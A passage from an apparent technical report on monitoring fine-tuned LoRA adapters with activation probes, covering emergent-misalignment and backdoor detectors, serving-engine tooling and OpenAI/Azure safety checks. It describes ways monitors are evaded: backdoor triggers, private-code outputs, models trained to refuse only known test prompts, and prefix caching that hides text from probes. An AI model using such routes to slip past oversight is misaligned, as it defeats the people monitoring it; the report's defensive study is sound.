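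Labelling becomes expensive for probes that read answers, since a hundred answers from each of 5,000 adapters would give the provider half a million to label. Tests on a tenant's own traffic are also expensive, because somebody has to confirm that the supposedly harmless requests are harmless. A provider therefore needs a way to choose where to focus that effort.

### Which probes and tenants come first?

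Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a frozen probe will lose on a changed model, without running any prompts through that model. Its inputs include the kind of update, the probe's subject and layer, the probe's accuracy on the base model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan compared the best of several machine-learning methods with the best of eight lookup tables, which use the average loss in similar cases as their prediction.

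Duan tested the predictor on unfamiliar cases by holding out one group at a time and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than random.

| What the predictor had not seen | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
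| the whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| the probe's subject | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| the model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for success. The predictor met it in three of the four tests, though only barely for an unseen subject. In the fourth test, on an unseen model, it showed no clear gain. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other.

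Retesting the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than other ways of choosing the same number of cases. Random choice would find 30% of the big drops, so a 38-point gain over it would still miss about a third.

Some of that gain may come from simply separating quantized cells from the rest, since quantization rarely causes big drops. If Duan ranked all the cells together, skipping the quantized third and choosing at random from the rest would have caught 44%. A provider whose tenants all use adapters can't benefit from that distinction.

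A more serious limitation is that the inputs contain almost no information about the individual adapter. Two hospitals that trained adapters of the same type for the same purpose on the same base model would get the same prediction. The predictor can help the provider decide to retest the privacy probe before the refusal probe, but to find the few dangerous adapters out of 5,000, the provider has to measure something on each one. A first round with 200 stored prompts per adapter would take a million passes and give a rough estimate of how far each adapter has moved the scores. Duan also presents the predictor as a way to order the retests, not to replace them.

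Traffic can also help decide which adapters to check first. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LoRAServe, analysed a week of production traffic from October 2025 at a company it calls Company X. For one base model in one region, the five busiest adapters received 72.4% of the requests, and each of the others received far less than 1%.

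There is little other public evidence. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model traffic that identifies the adapter behind each request. Downloads of public adapters are also uneven, with 1% of the adapters receiving 30% of the downloads, but download counts don't measure use.

If the provider's traffic is this uneven, thoroughly testing the few busiest adapters would prevent most of the false alarms. Suppose the fleet receives a million harmless requests a day and the false-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2% on every adapter. The five busiest adapters would account for about 7,200 of the 10,000 extra alarms. But the ranking by traffic needs regular updating, because one of Company X's five busiest adapters had steady traffic for most of the week and then surged.

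Traffic is a poor guide to missed harm, because a customer who trains an adapter for a harmful purpose may need only a few requests. Even the adapters with the least traffic therefore need at least the automated test. Sampling their live traffic can't replace that test, because requests arrive too slowly. If the other 4,995 adapters shared the remaining 276,000 daily requests equally, each would get about 55, and the provider would need 18 days to collect a sample of 1,000 from any one of them.

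### Can a provider screen the adapter itself?

The tests so far check whether a monitor still works. Before an adapter serves any traffic, a provider could also test whether it has made the model dangerous. One danger is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a monitor for this that reads activations during training. It works in three steps:

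1. On the starting model, find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction runs from the average activation under system prompts that contradict the trait to the average under prompts that embody it.
2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average their activations, and measure how far that average has moved along each direction. The result is seven numbers.
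3. Feed these numbers to a small statistical model, which predicts the share of misaligned answers the model would give. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Each of the seven numbers is v·d̄, where v is the unit vector for a trait and d̄ is the average displacement of the activations, divided by the length of the starting average to make different models comparable. This is the same kind of quantity as the w·d that moves a probe's score, but here the provider wants to detect the displacement.

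The monitor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. The alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, so the monitor can reduce the need for repeated behavioural tests but rarely gives advance warning.

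The choice of directions matters. A monitor that used only the total distance the activations had moved missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or careful answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was not just detecting that training had happened.

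The monitor did much worse on some new models. After being fitted on the smaller models, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints on Qwen2.5-14B. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, it missed none without refitting. A provider can't know in advance whether the monitor will work on a new base model, so it should expect to refit the monitor for each one. In the original experiment, fitting required 12 training runs per model, with behavioural tests at every checkpoint.

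The monitor also never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when training began. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at cutoffs of 5% to 15%, and at a cutoff of 22% it still missed 21% of the dangerous ones. It probably fails on these models because it measures change from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned may change little during training. This could matter when a customer continues training an earlier adapter. Measuring change from the provider's base model instead of the earlier adapter might avoid the problem.

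Longer training can cause false alarms. Training on 5,000 harmless general examples moved activations so far that an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adjusting for the number of training steps reduced that to at most 2.8% on any model, without missing any dangerous checkpoints in the long runs. Customers' datasets vary widely in size, so a provider would need a similar correction.

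Running the monitor once on each finished adapter would take 575,000 passes for the fleet. The number of harmless adapters it would flag is less clear. It flagged none of the final models from the 24 harmless runs on number sequences and careful sports answers. Even if those runs were fully independent, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 12%, or nearly 600 of 5,000 adapters.

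### Scanning for missing safety training

Another kind of screen checks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. Glen Messenger of Google Cloud built one called AMS, the Activation-based Model Scanner, and describes it in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety concepts. In one pair, one prompt is about building an explosive device at home and the other is about building a birdhouse at home. For each concept, the scanner measures how far apart the model's activations are for the two groups of prompts, and a model passes if the gap exceeds 3.5 standard deviations for all three concepts. An optional second stage checks whether the direction from one group's activations to the other's matches the direction in a trusted copy of the model.

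A scan takes 96 passes and 10 to 40 seconds on an A100 GPU, so scanning 5,000 adapters would take 14 to 56 hours. But when Messenger set the cutoffs without using the model being tested, the scanner classified only 10 of 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 45% to 88%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The measured gaps are also noisy, and their 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the passing score.

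The 14 models are developers' chat models, base models without safety training, and models deliberately altered to stop refusing, rather than typical customer adapters. None is a harmless specialised fine-tune, such as one for a law firm, so the results don't show how often the scanner would flag one. The scanner also failed to flag DarkIdol, the fine-tuned model that rarely refuses. Fine-tuning services let customers train models on examples in the same way, so this may be the most important case to catch.

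Testing DarkIdol directly with harmful requests would have exposed it. Messenger also gave each model 20 such requests and checked whether it refused, which took two to three minutes per model. Testing 5,000 adapters this way would take 7 to 10 days on one GPU, or less if the provider batches the requests, so the scanner doesn't seem to save enough time to justify skipping the direct test. However, a customer can get around that test by training a model to refuse well-known test prompts and comply with other harmful requests.

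A *backdoor* is even harder to find by prompting the model, because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for backdoors in the adapter's matrices without running the model. In backdoored adapters, the correction's strength was more concentrated in a few of its r directions than in harmless ones. The detector cleanly separated harmless from backdoored adapters on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, after it was calibrated on 400 harmless adapters per model.

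A check of an adapter's weights needs no forward passes, so a provider could run it on every upload. But real tenants use different ranks and very different data, and a harmless adapter for one narrow task might also concentrate its strength in a few directions. Weights are probably less useful for detecting emergent misalignment. In the trait-space experiments, a monitor that used the overall size of the adapter's correction missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used the size at each layer missed 17%.

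The provider can also inspect the customer's training data, but harmful intent doesn't always show there. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies that induced emergent misalignment with harmless or unrelated data. The provider therefore still needs to test the trained adapter, even when the dataset looks clean.

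## Can a serving engine run probes on traffic from many adapters at once?

Once a provider has chosen a probe and a threshold for each adapter, it has to apply them to live requests. This should add little computation, because the model already computes the activations that the probes read. But serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang normally discard activations soon after computing them.

### Why it is hard to get activations out of an engine

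One reason is the size of the activations. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of activations from Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Ten such prompts a second would produce 2.7 GB per second.

The engine also has to reserve GPU memory for any activations it keeps, and the KV cache already takes most of the memory left after the model is loaded. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB GPU with a cache for 351,104 tokens. Keeping activations from four layers for that many tokens, at 4,096 numbers per layer, would take another 11.5 GB.

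A monitor doesn't need to keep the activations, though. A linear probe reduces each one to a single number, so the scores for an 8,000-token prompt take about 32 KB. Running the probe on the GPU alongside the model mostly solves the size problem.

The way engines speed up generation is a bigger obstacle to live monitoring. Each generation step is a long series of small GPU operations, and the CPU normally launches each one separately. When the batch is small, launching the operations can take longer than running them. Engines therefore record the series once, as a *CUDA graph*, and replay it with a single command. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes the aim as removing this launch overhead. Researchers usually read activations with a *hook*, Python code that runs whenever a layer finishes. A replayed graph contains only GPU operations, so the hook never runs,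 and tools that depend on hooks have to turn the graphs off.

Batching adds a bookkeeping problem, because each step mixes rows from many requests. The engine also cuts long prompts into chunks so they don't delay other requests. Suppose a step contains one new token for a law firm, a 512-token chunk of a hospital's prompt and one new token for a bank. Row 1 belongs to the law firm, rows 2 to 513 to the hospital and row 514 to the bank. The next step will have a different layout, so a monitoring tool has to work it out again each time from the scheduler's records, as Khatri's Undercurrent does. A mistake could attribute one tenant's activations to another.

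Even the right row may not contain the kind of vector the probe was trained on. For Llama-type models, vLLM doesn't add a layer's last output to the residual stream until the next layer begins. A simple hook would read only that output, so a probe trained on the residual stream would give meaningless scores without any error message. Undercurrent adds the output to the residual stream before passing the sum to the probe.

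### Tools for reading activations

vLLM has had a built-in extraction feature since version 0.18. It borrows from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a route for passing them on. The new feature attaches a dummy draft model that generates nothing and only stores the activations in its own cache. Another component then writes them to disk.

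vLLM's documentation page, *Hidden State Extraction*, recommends the feature for training draft models and for offline analysis. The feature saves activations for prompt tokens by default, and for answers on request. The operator has to turn off chunking for long prompts, although Schmitt-Ulms presents compatibility with chunking as an advantage of the design. Without chunking, one tenant's long prompt could delay everyone else's answers on a shared server. The feature therefore suits a provider collecting activations for calibration, but not one monitoring live traffic.

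IBM's vLLM Hook comes closer to a live monitor. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that captures activations at chosen layers, or the intermediate vectors that attention uses. The November 2026 version keeps CUDA graphs on by default and works with an ordinary vLLM server. The paper describes the slowdown as small but gives no figure. The project's page, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, reports that capturing only the last token adds a delay that doesn't grow with prompt length. In one example, a probe reads the last prompt token before an agent acts and estimates whether the next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's output. A separate program analyses the activations after the engine returns them, so the plug-in is better suited to checking a prompt or a finished answer than to stopping an answer halfway.

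Cooney's *vLLM-lens* may be the most useful tool for a provider with adapters to test, because it explicitly supports LoRA. Each request can name an adapter and have its own settings for reading or changing activations, even when the engine batches it with others. The tool copies the residual stream to main memory and returns it with the finished response. This works well for running stored prompts through thousands of adapters, but the activations arrive too late to interrupt an answer. The tool relies on hooks, so it runs without CUDA graphs.

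Khatri's Undercurrent is the tool in this group built specifically to act during generation. It can stop a request when a probe's score is too high, but vLLM usually produces at least one more token first. Its vLLM version is experimental, runs only without CUDA graphs, and has no published measurements of GPU overhead.

One of its settings lets an operator make the engine wait for a probe's result, up to a time limit, but on vLLM this delays every request in the batch, including those of other tenants. Running the probe alongside generation avoids the wait, but a slow probe can fall behind. On a laptop, Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long as a generation step. The probe missed about half of the activations when the software was allowed to drop them, and throughput fell by 53% when the software had to process them all.

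| Tool | What it captures | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's extraction | activations at chosen layers | GPU memory, disk writes, no chunking of prompts | collecting calibration data |
| vLLM Hook v1 | activations, or attention's queries and keys | a "small" slowdown, without a figure | checking prompts and finished answers |
| vLLM-lens | residual stream | no CUDA graphs | offline tests of adapters |
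| Undercurrent | residual stream and outputs of parts of a layer | no CUDA graphs | live monitoring, experimentally |

### What turning off the graphs costs

*ProbeX*, one developer's open benchmark, measured the slowdown from turning off CUDA graphs on vLLM and SGLang. With one request at a time, the time per token increased by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. A token that took 10 milliseconds on vLLM would take about 29.

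The benchmark compares this with a custom operation recorded inside the graph, which copies the residual stream at a chosen layer into a fixed GPU memory buffer that a probe can read. The operation added about 0% to the time per token. The copied activations matched those from an ordinary research library almost exactly (cosine similarity 0.9999), and a refusal probe reading from the buffer had an AUROC of 0.994 on XSTest. A live probe can therefore add almost no time per token, but only if the engine's compiled code includes the reading step.

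The 194% penalty is probably higher than it would be on a busy server, because a larger batch gives the GPU more work per launch. But multi-LoRA serving adds small operations at each adapted matrix, and without graphs the CPU has to launch those too. ProbeX covers three models and several kinds of quantization but describes no test with adapters, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. Adapters and graphs can be used together. An example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* starts a server with several adapters and sets the largest batch size for which the server should record graphs.

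### What a probe misses when the prompt is cached

A probe can read only the activations that the engine computes. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, *prefix caching* lets the engine reuse the stored KV cache for that text instead of processing the text again. This helps tenants a great deal because their software often puts the same long instructions before every user's question.

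The cache stores what later tokens need for attention, but not the residual stream that a probe reads. A probe on the last prompt token still works, because the engine always recomputes at least that token, and that token can attend to the cached text. In ProbeX's test, its activation had a cosine similarity of 0.99997 with the activation computed without the cache. Probes that read earlier tokens missed 94.4% of them on a workload with shared prefixes. A 1,700-token standard prompt followed by a 100-token question would give the same figure, because the engine would compute only 100 of the 1,800 tokens.

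This also makes a fixed threshold unreliable for a probe that averages over the prompt. Suppose the probe gives each token of the standard prompt a score of 0 and each token of the question a score of 3. When the engine processes the whole prompt, the average is 0.17. When the first 1,700 tokens come from the cache, the probe scores only the question, and the average is 3. The monitor could therefore pass or flag the same request depending only on whether those tokens were cached.

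Caching can hide harmful text from a probe as well. If a monitor blocks a request because of a passage in the middle of a long document, the user could send the document again. The engine might then take the passage from the cache, and the probe would not run on it.

ProbeX tested one remedy, recomputing the cached tokens, and found that it cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. Saving the probe's scores along with the cache should reduce throughput much less. A token's activation depends only on the weights and the text up to that point, so its score stays valid as long as the cache entry does. For a linear probe that averages over tokens, the server could store one sum for each block of cached tokens. With 16 tokens per block and four bytes per sum, the 1,700-token prompt would need about 425 bytes. For a probe that looks for the most suspicious stretch, the server would have to store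 every token's score, or about 6.8 KB. It would have to discard these scores whenever the provider changed the probe.

ProbeX did not test this, but vLLM's extraction feature uses a similar idea. It stores whole activations in the same kind of paged memory as the KV cache. According to Schmitt-Ulms, this makes them compatible with prefix caching.

### How engines keep tenants' caches apart

Saved scores are safe to reuse only with the adapter that produced them. The engines already enforce this rule for the KV cache, because the same text produces different entries under different adapters. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, vLLM divides the cache into blocks and gives each one a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its tokens, the previous block's hash and extra values such as the adapter's identifier. A request can reuse a block only if the hashes match. Storing scores under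 the same hashes would keep each score with the right adapter.

SGLang has a similar safeguard. It attaches an extra key to the token sequence. According to *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, entries with different keys never share a prefix, even when their tokens are identical.

vLLM can also add a secret value, called a salt, to the first block's hash. Without one, a user could send a guessed prompt and infer from a fast response that somebody else had recently sent the same text. The salt stops this by limiting reuse to requests that share it. A provider that gives each tenant its own salt protects them from one another, but tenants then can't share cached work even when their adapters would allow it.

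### Adapters that leave the prompt alone

Activated LoRA, the variant that can reuse the base model's cache, would make such sharing possible. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, apply the adapter only from a certain point in the text, marked by a short *invocation sequence*. In the notation used for ordinary adapters, the output at an adapted matrix is

- xW for tokens before the invocation sequence
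- xW + xAB for the invocation sequence and everything after it

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the adapter's later changes cannot affect tokens before the sequence. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all the internal states before that point are identical to the base model's. For a probe on Activated LoRA traffic, the displacement d is therefore zero at every layer for most of the prompt. Freezing the lower layers instead keeps d at zero for every token of a fixed text, but only in those layers.

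A probe that averages over these early tokens would therefore give the same score as on the base model, and the provider wouldn't have to adjust the threshold for each adapter. The invocation sequence usually comes at the end of the prompt, so the adapter affects the token that a last-token probe reads. The provider could read the token just before the sequence instead, after calibrating the probe for that position once on the base model.

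The guarantee depends on where the invocation sequence appears. In Li and colleagues' version of vLLM, each adapter's configuration file specifies its own sequence. If a tenant chose a sequence found at the start of every prompt, its adapter would be active throughout. A provider that relied on the guarantee would have to choose the sequence itself and control where it appears.

Caching is again a problem, because the tokens whose activations match the base model's are the ones the server can take from the cache, where a probe can't read them. Li and colleagues leave the adapter's identifier out of the hash for blocks before the invocation. In a test where the base model answered a 1,024-token prompt and an adapter then evaluated the answer, 84% of what the adapter needed was in the cache, compared with 0% for ordinary LoRA. An averaging probe would have had little left to read. Saved scores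 would solve this especially well here, because a score computed once on the base model would be valid for every activated adapter, provided the tenants' requests use the same salt.

This design provides the base model's representation of the prompt without a second pass, but it still misses private codes. It doesn't help with answers, because the adapter is active for every generated token.

The larger difficulty is that tenants would have to train their adapters in this form. Greenewald and colleagues designed it for short, specialised tasks such as judging an answer, and found accuracy competitive with ordinary LoRA, sometimes using a higher rank. Li and colleagues mention a slight loss of accuracy on more complex tasks, including those with longer outputs, and much of a law firm's or hospital's work would be of this kind. They also report answers up to 58 times faster, but only for very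 long prompts that the base model had just processed. Most tenants' requests contain new text, so the time saved would usually be limited to processing their standard instructions.

Support in serving engines is also limited. Li and colleagues' code is a modified copy of vLLM. Goodhart's *aLoRA Support* added the format to llama.cpp, another open-source engine, but Kliukovkin notes that llama.cpp doesn't put requests for different adapters in the same batch.

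### Choosing the right probe for each row

With ordinary adapters, the server has to select the right monitor settings for each request. The adapter name that each request already carries could also select a probe and threshold:

1. When the server loads an adapter, it also loads that adapter's monitor settings, consisting of a weight vector w, a constant b and a threshold T. If the provider uses a realignment map, it combines the map with w in advance.
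2. At each step, the server works out which request each row belongs to and which adapter k that request uses.
3. At the probe's layer, it calculates wₖ·h + bₖ for each row's activation h.
4. It combines the scores of each request's tokens, including any it saved with the cache, and compares the result with Tₖ.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the server stops the request or sends it to a more expensive monitor.

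The simplest version uses the same probe for every adapter and varies only the threshold. In the example below, the hospital's adapter has raised and spread out the scores of harmless prompts, so its threshold is higher. The third customer's adapter is new and has no settings yet.

| Adapter | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| law firm | 2.6 | 2.33 | flag |
| hospital | 2.6 | 3.30 | pass |
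| new customer | 2.6 | none | send to a text classifier |

Using a different probe for each adapter shouldn't slow the server down much. SGLang allows at most eight adapters in a batch by default, so the server could score every row with all eight probes in one matrix multiplication and keep only the score from the probe for that row's adapter. With 32 rows and 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes about 2 million operations, while running an 8-billion-parameter model on those rows takes about 500 billion. ProbeX found that a standard matrix-multiplication library was faster than its own specialised code when several probes ran together.

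The selection can also work with CUDA graphs. The graph would always read weights and thresholds from the same memory addresses, and the server would update the values there between steps. Li and colleagues similarly use a fixed-size mask to mark which tokens the adapter should affect.

No published system appears to combine all of these features. Undercurrent matches rows to requests, vLLM-lens accepts an adapter and activation settings in the same request, and ProbeX reads activations without turning off graphs, but none of them describes choosing a probe, map or threshold by adapter. Research on multi-LoRA serving doesn't address this either. Kliukovkin found that only one of 62 systems had trust as a design goal, and that system aims to keep activations private.

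The provider should identify each adapter by a fingerprint of its weights rather than by name, because names can be reused. SGLang lets an operator replace an adapter while the server is running, and its documentation shows an unrelated rank-256 adapter replacing a rank-4 one under the same name, "lora0". If the server looked up thresholds by name, it would apply those calibrated for the old adapter to the new one. The provider should treat any adapter with an unfamiliar fingerprint as untested.

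## What do providers say they do?

No published system chooses a probe or a threshold by adapter, but companies have been selling fine-tuned models for years. OpenAI and Microsoft both say they test each tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft says it also runs text classifiers on live requests and answers. Neither company mentions a probe when describing these checks, though that doesn't rule one out. Other hosts, such as Amazon, Google, Together AI and Fireworks, may work quite differently.

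### OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service

OpenAI has been winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform since May 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones. |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to train new models. |
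| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with every version tuned from them. |

As of early December 2026, only organisations that already use a tuned model can train another. If one of them tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day, it will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, but it doesn't say whether this includes tuned versions. The announcement covers only the self-serve platform, so OpenAI may still tune models for large customers under private contracts.

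In an older announcement, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service. That is far more than the 5,000 adapters in the earlier calculations, although many of the models may never have served real users.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has instead extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. It reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these models, an average of billions per customer. Microsoft also lets tuned models run for some time after it retires the underlying model. A provider that monitored tuned models with probes would therefore have to maintain probes for models it no longer sells.

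Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also listed eleven models that Azure customers could choose from in May 2026, some only in preview. Eight came from OpenAI and the others from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model would need its own probe, with its own layer and threshold, even before customers trained any adapters. One text classifier can cover all eleven, which may be partly why Microsoft relies on text classifiers.

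### What happens before a tuned model is released

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a test of the new model's behaviour when training ends. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors and "illicit" advice. None of the categories is specifically about weapons or hacking, though the illicit category probably covers some of both. OpenAI blocks the model if failures on the test examples in any category exceed that category's threshold. The customer can see which categories failed.

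The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of examples, so readers can't work out how often the test blocks harmless models. But having 13 categories makes a false alarm more likely than having one would. If a harmless model had a 1% risk of failing each category by chance, and the categories were independent, its risk of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. To keep the overall risk at 1%, OpenAI would need to keep the risk in each category to about 0.08%.

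In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes getting inconsistent verdicts from OpenAI's safety test. The customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, and the model passed. When the customer trained again with the same data, settings and random seed, the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that a provider should record which version of a test each adapter passed, because verdicts from different versions may not be comparable.

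Microsoft's test is similar but covers fewer kinds of harm. According to its 2025 document *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and looks for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. The document names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A 2026 account of how Microsoft handles customers' data also describes safety evaluations of tuned models but doesn't limit them to those three.

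These tests measure whether the model gives harmful answers, not whether a monitor still works on it. A law firm's adapter could pass every category and still triple a probe's false-positive rate. Microsoft logs only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". To use this test's records to set a probe's threshold for each adapter, the provider would have to store scores as well.

A customer can also hide harmful behaviour from the test. A model that gives harmful answers only in a private code, like the models in the CIFR benchmark, could pass a test made of ordinary questions.

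Both companies also let customers train a tuned model further and use intermediate versions saved during training, called checkpoints. For monitoring purposes, each further-trained model and each checkpoint is a new adapter. Microsoft runs its safety evaluation before it releases the checkpoint from a paused job. OpenAI's guide describes testing the model once the job is complete, but does not specify whether OpenAI tests the last three checkpoints separately.

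### Checking the training data

Microsoft screens the customer's examples before training starts, using the same four categories as its test of the finished model. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Customers can't change the thresholds in either check, even if they have changed the filters on their live traffic.

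Automatic checks on training data can block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a job that had failed because of violent content. The organisation needed the violent examples to train a classifier. It already had approval to modify its live content filters, but that approval didn't cover training data. The code of conduct that Microsoft published later that spring explicitly allows customers to use otherwise prohibited content to train their own safety systems, so a customer could follow the rules and still fail the automatic check.

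OpenAI seems to screen training data too, although the evidence comes from its customers. In a forum thread called *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe, although the customer believed it was clean. The customer says there are many similar threads but no clear explanation of what triggers the error. Another participant complains that OpenAI can accept a dataset and then block it a month later.

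Even a consistent data screen can't catch every dangerous job. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) collected eight attacks that basic content moderation of the dataset doesn't detect, all from earlier research. It proposes an auditing agent, a language model that can inspect the training data and question the model from before and after training. The agent then gives the job a risk score. The researchers tested it on these attacks and five harmless fine-tunes in more than 1,400 audits.

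Comparing the two versions of the model is a sensible addition, because an auditor that sees only the data has to guess what the model will learn from it. But five harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate on a provider's fleet. Auditing the same five repeatedly shows how consistently the agent judges them, but doesn't show how it would judge 5,000 others.

### What Azure runs on live traffic

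Microsoft says that for the models it sells directly, "base or fine-tuned", it filters prompts and answers in real time according to the thresholds set for the deployment. The filter consists of several separate classifiers that Microsoft runs alongside the served model, so an adapter can't change how they classify a given text.

Microsoft's classifiers rate the severity of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high. Other classifiers can check for jailbreaks, copied text and code from public repositories.

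These classifiers come from Azure AI Content Safety, the service that did so badly in ExpGuard's test of specialised text. This is probably partly because dangerous medical advice or a request to disguise a fraud doesn't fit easily into any of the four categories. The result is still worrying for a provider whose tenants include banks and hospitals, because the filter may miss the kinds of harm that a specialised adapter makes more likely.

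Customers can attach a different filter configuration to each deployment, so a law firm and a hospital can have different thresholds. These settings reflect how strict each customer wants its filter to be, unlike a probe's per-adapter thresholds, which correct for shifted scores.

Microsoft's overview appears to label its filter settings the wrong way round. It labels "low" the "least restrictive" setting and "high" the "most restrictive". But as the overview describes them, the low setting flags content of low severity and above, while the high setting flags only the most severe content. A cautious customer who went by the labels would therefore get the weakest filter short of turning it off.

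Turning content filtering off usually requires approval. In December 2025, Microsoft let all customers choose between low, medium and high filter settings, but only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and it wasn't accepting new ones. For models on *serverless* endpoints, where customers pay for access without reserving a machine, Microsoft lets customers disable filtering for an individual endpoint themselves, either when they deploy the model or later.

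A filter on a tuned model may also stop applying when an agent uses the model. In Microsoft's system, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the model's, while an agent without one inherits the model's. If a hospital filters violent content in its tuned model's prompts and answers, then builds an agent on that model with a guardrail that doesn't check tool calls, Microsoft scans neither the agent's instructions to its tools nor the text the tools return. A provider that audits its monitoring therefore has to check which guardrail is active for each application, as well as which one belongs to each adapter.

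Microsoft has a second, slower check, called abuse monitoring, that looks for patterns of misuse across many requests. If it detects signs of repeated abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Language models do most of the reviewing, and Microsoft employees review some cases. With approval, customers can opt out of the human review and the storage it requires, but the automated review may continue. Microsoft can limit or suspend a customer's access if it finds severe or repeated abuse.

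This could catch a tenant whose individual requests all look borderline. For human review, Microsoft separates the stored data by the customer's Azure resource, an account-like unit that can contain several deployments. Microsoft doesn't specify whether it counts suspicious requests by adapter. If it counts them by resource instead, one misbehaving adapter could be hard to notice among a customer's busier ones.

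Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure itself and doesn't give OpenAI access to customers' prompts, answers or training data. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents OpenAI from seeing how a tuned version of its model behaves in use, so OpenAI can't provide backup safety monitoring.

### Does Azure keep one base model in memory for everyone?

Microsoft tunes models with LoRA, which would let it serve many customers from one copy of the base model, but it could also merge each adapter into a separate copy.

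The prices don't show whether each customer gets its own machine, either. Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed model, whether or not anyone uses it, and deletes a deployment after 15 days without requests. A company could charge by the hour for a separate machine or for a place on a shared one. OpenAI discloses even less in its guide, where it promises "a full model checkpoint" after each pass through the training data. That could be a complete set of weights or just a usable adapter.

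Whether a provider merges adapters into the base model would affect the resources monitoring needs more than its accuracy, since Duan's frozen probes did equally well on merged and unmerged adapters. If every tenant has a merged copy, the provider has to load the base model separately to run a second pass without the adapter.

### Who is responsible?

Microsoft's code of conduct puts much of the responsibility on customers, even though Microsoft filters their traffic. Customers must put "strong technical controls" on inputs and outputs, test their applications thoroughly and continuously, and provide human oversight and a way for users to report problems. Microsoft can withdraw access from customers who break the rules. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide also tells customers to evaluate their own models, since its 13 categories don't cover every use.

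Customers are well placed to do some of this monitoring. A law firm knows what its users normally ask and can recognise a false alarm more easily than Microsoft can. But customers who reach a model through an API normally receive text, not activations, so only the company that hosts the model can build a probe or check whether an existing one still works.

| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
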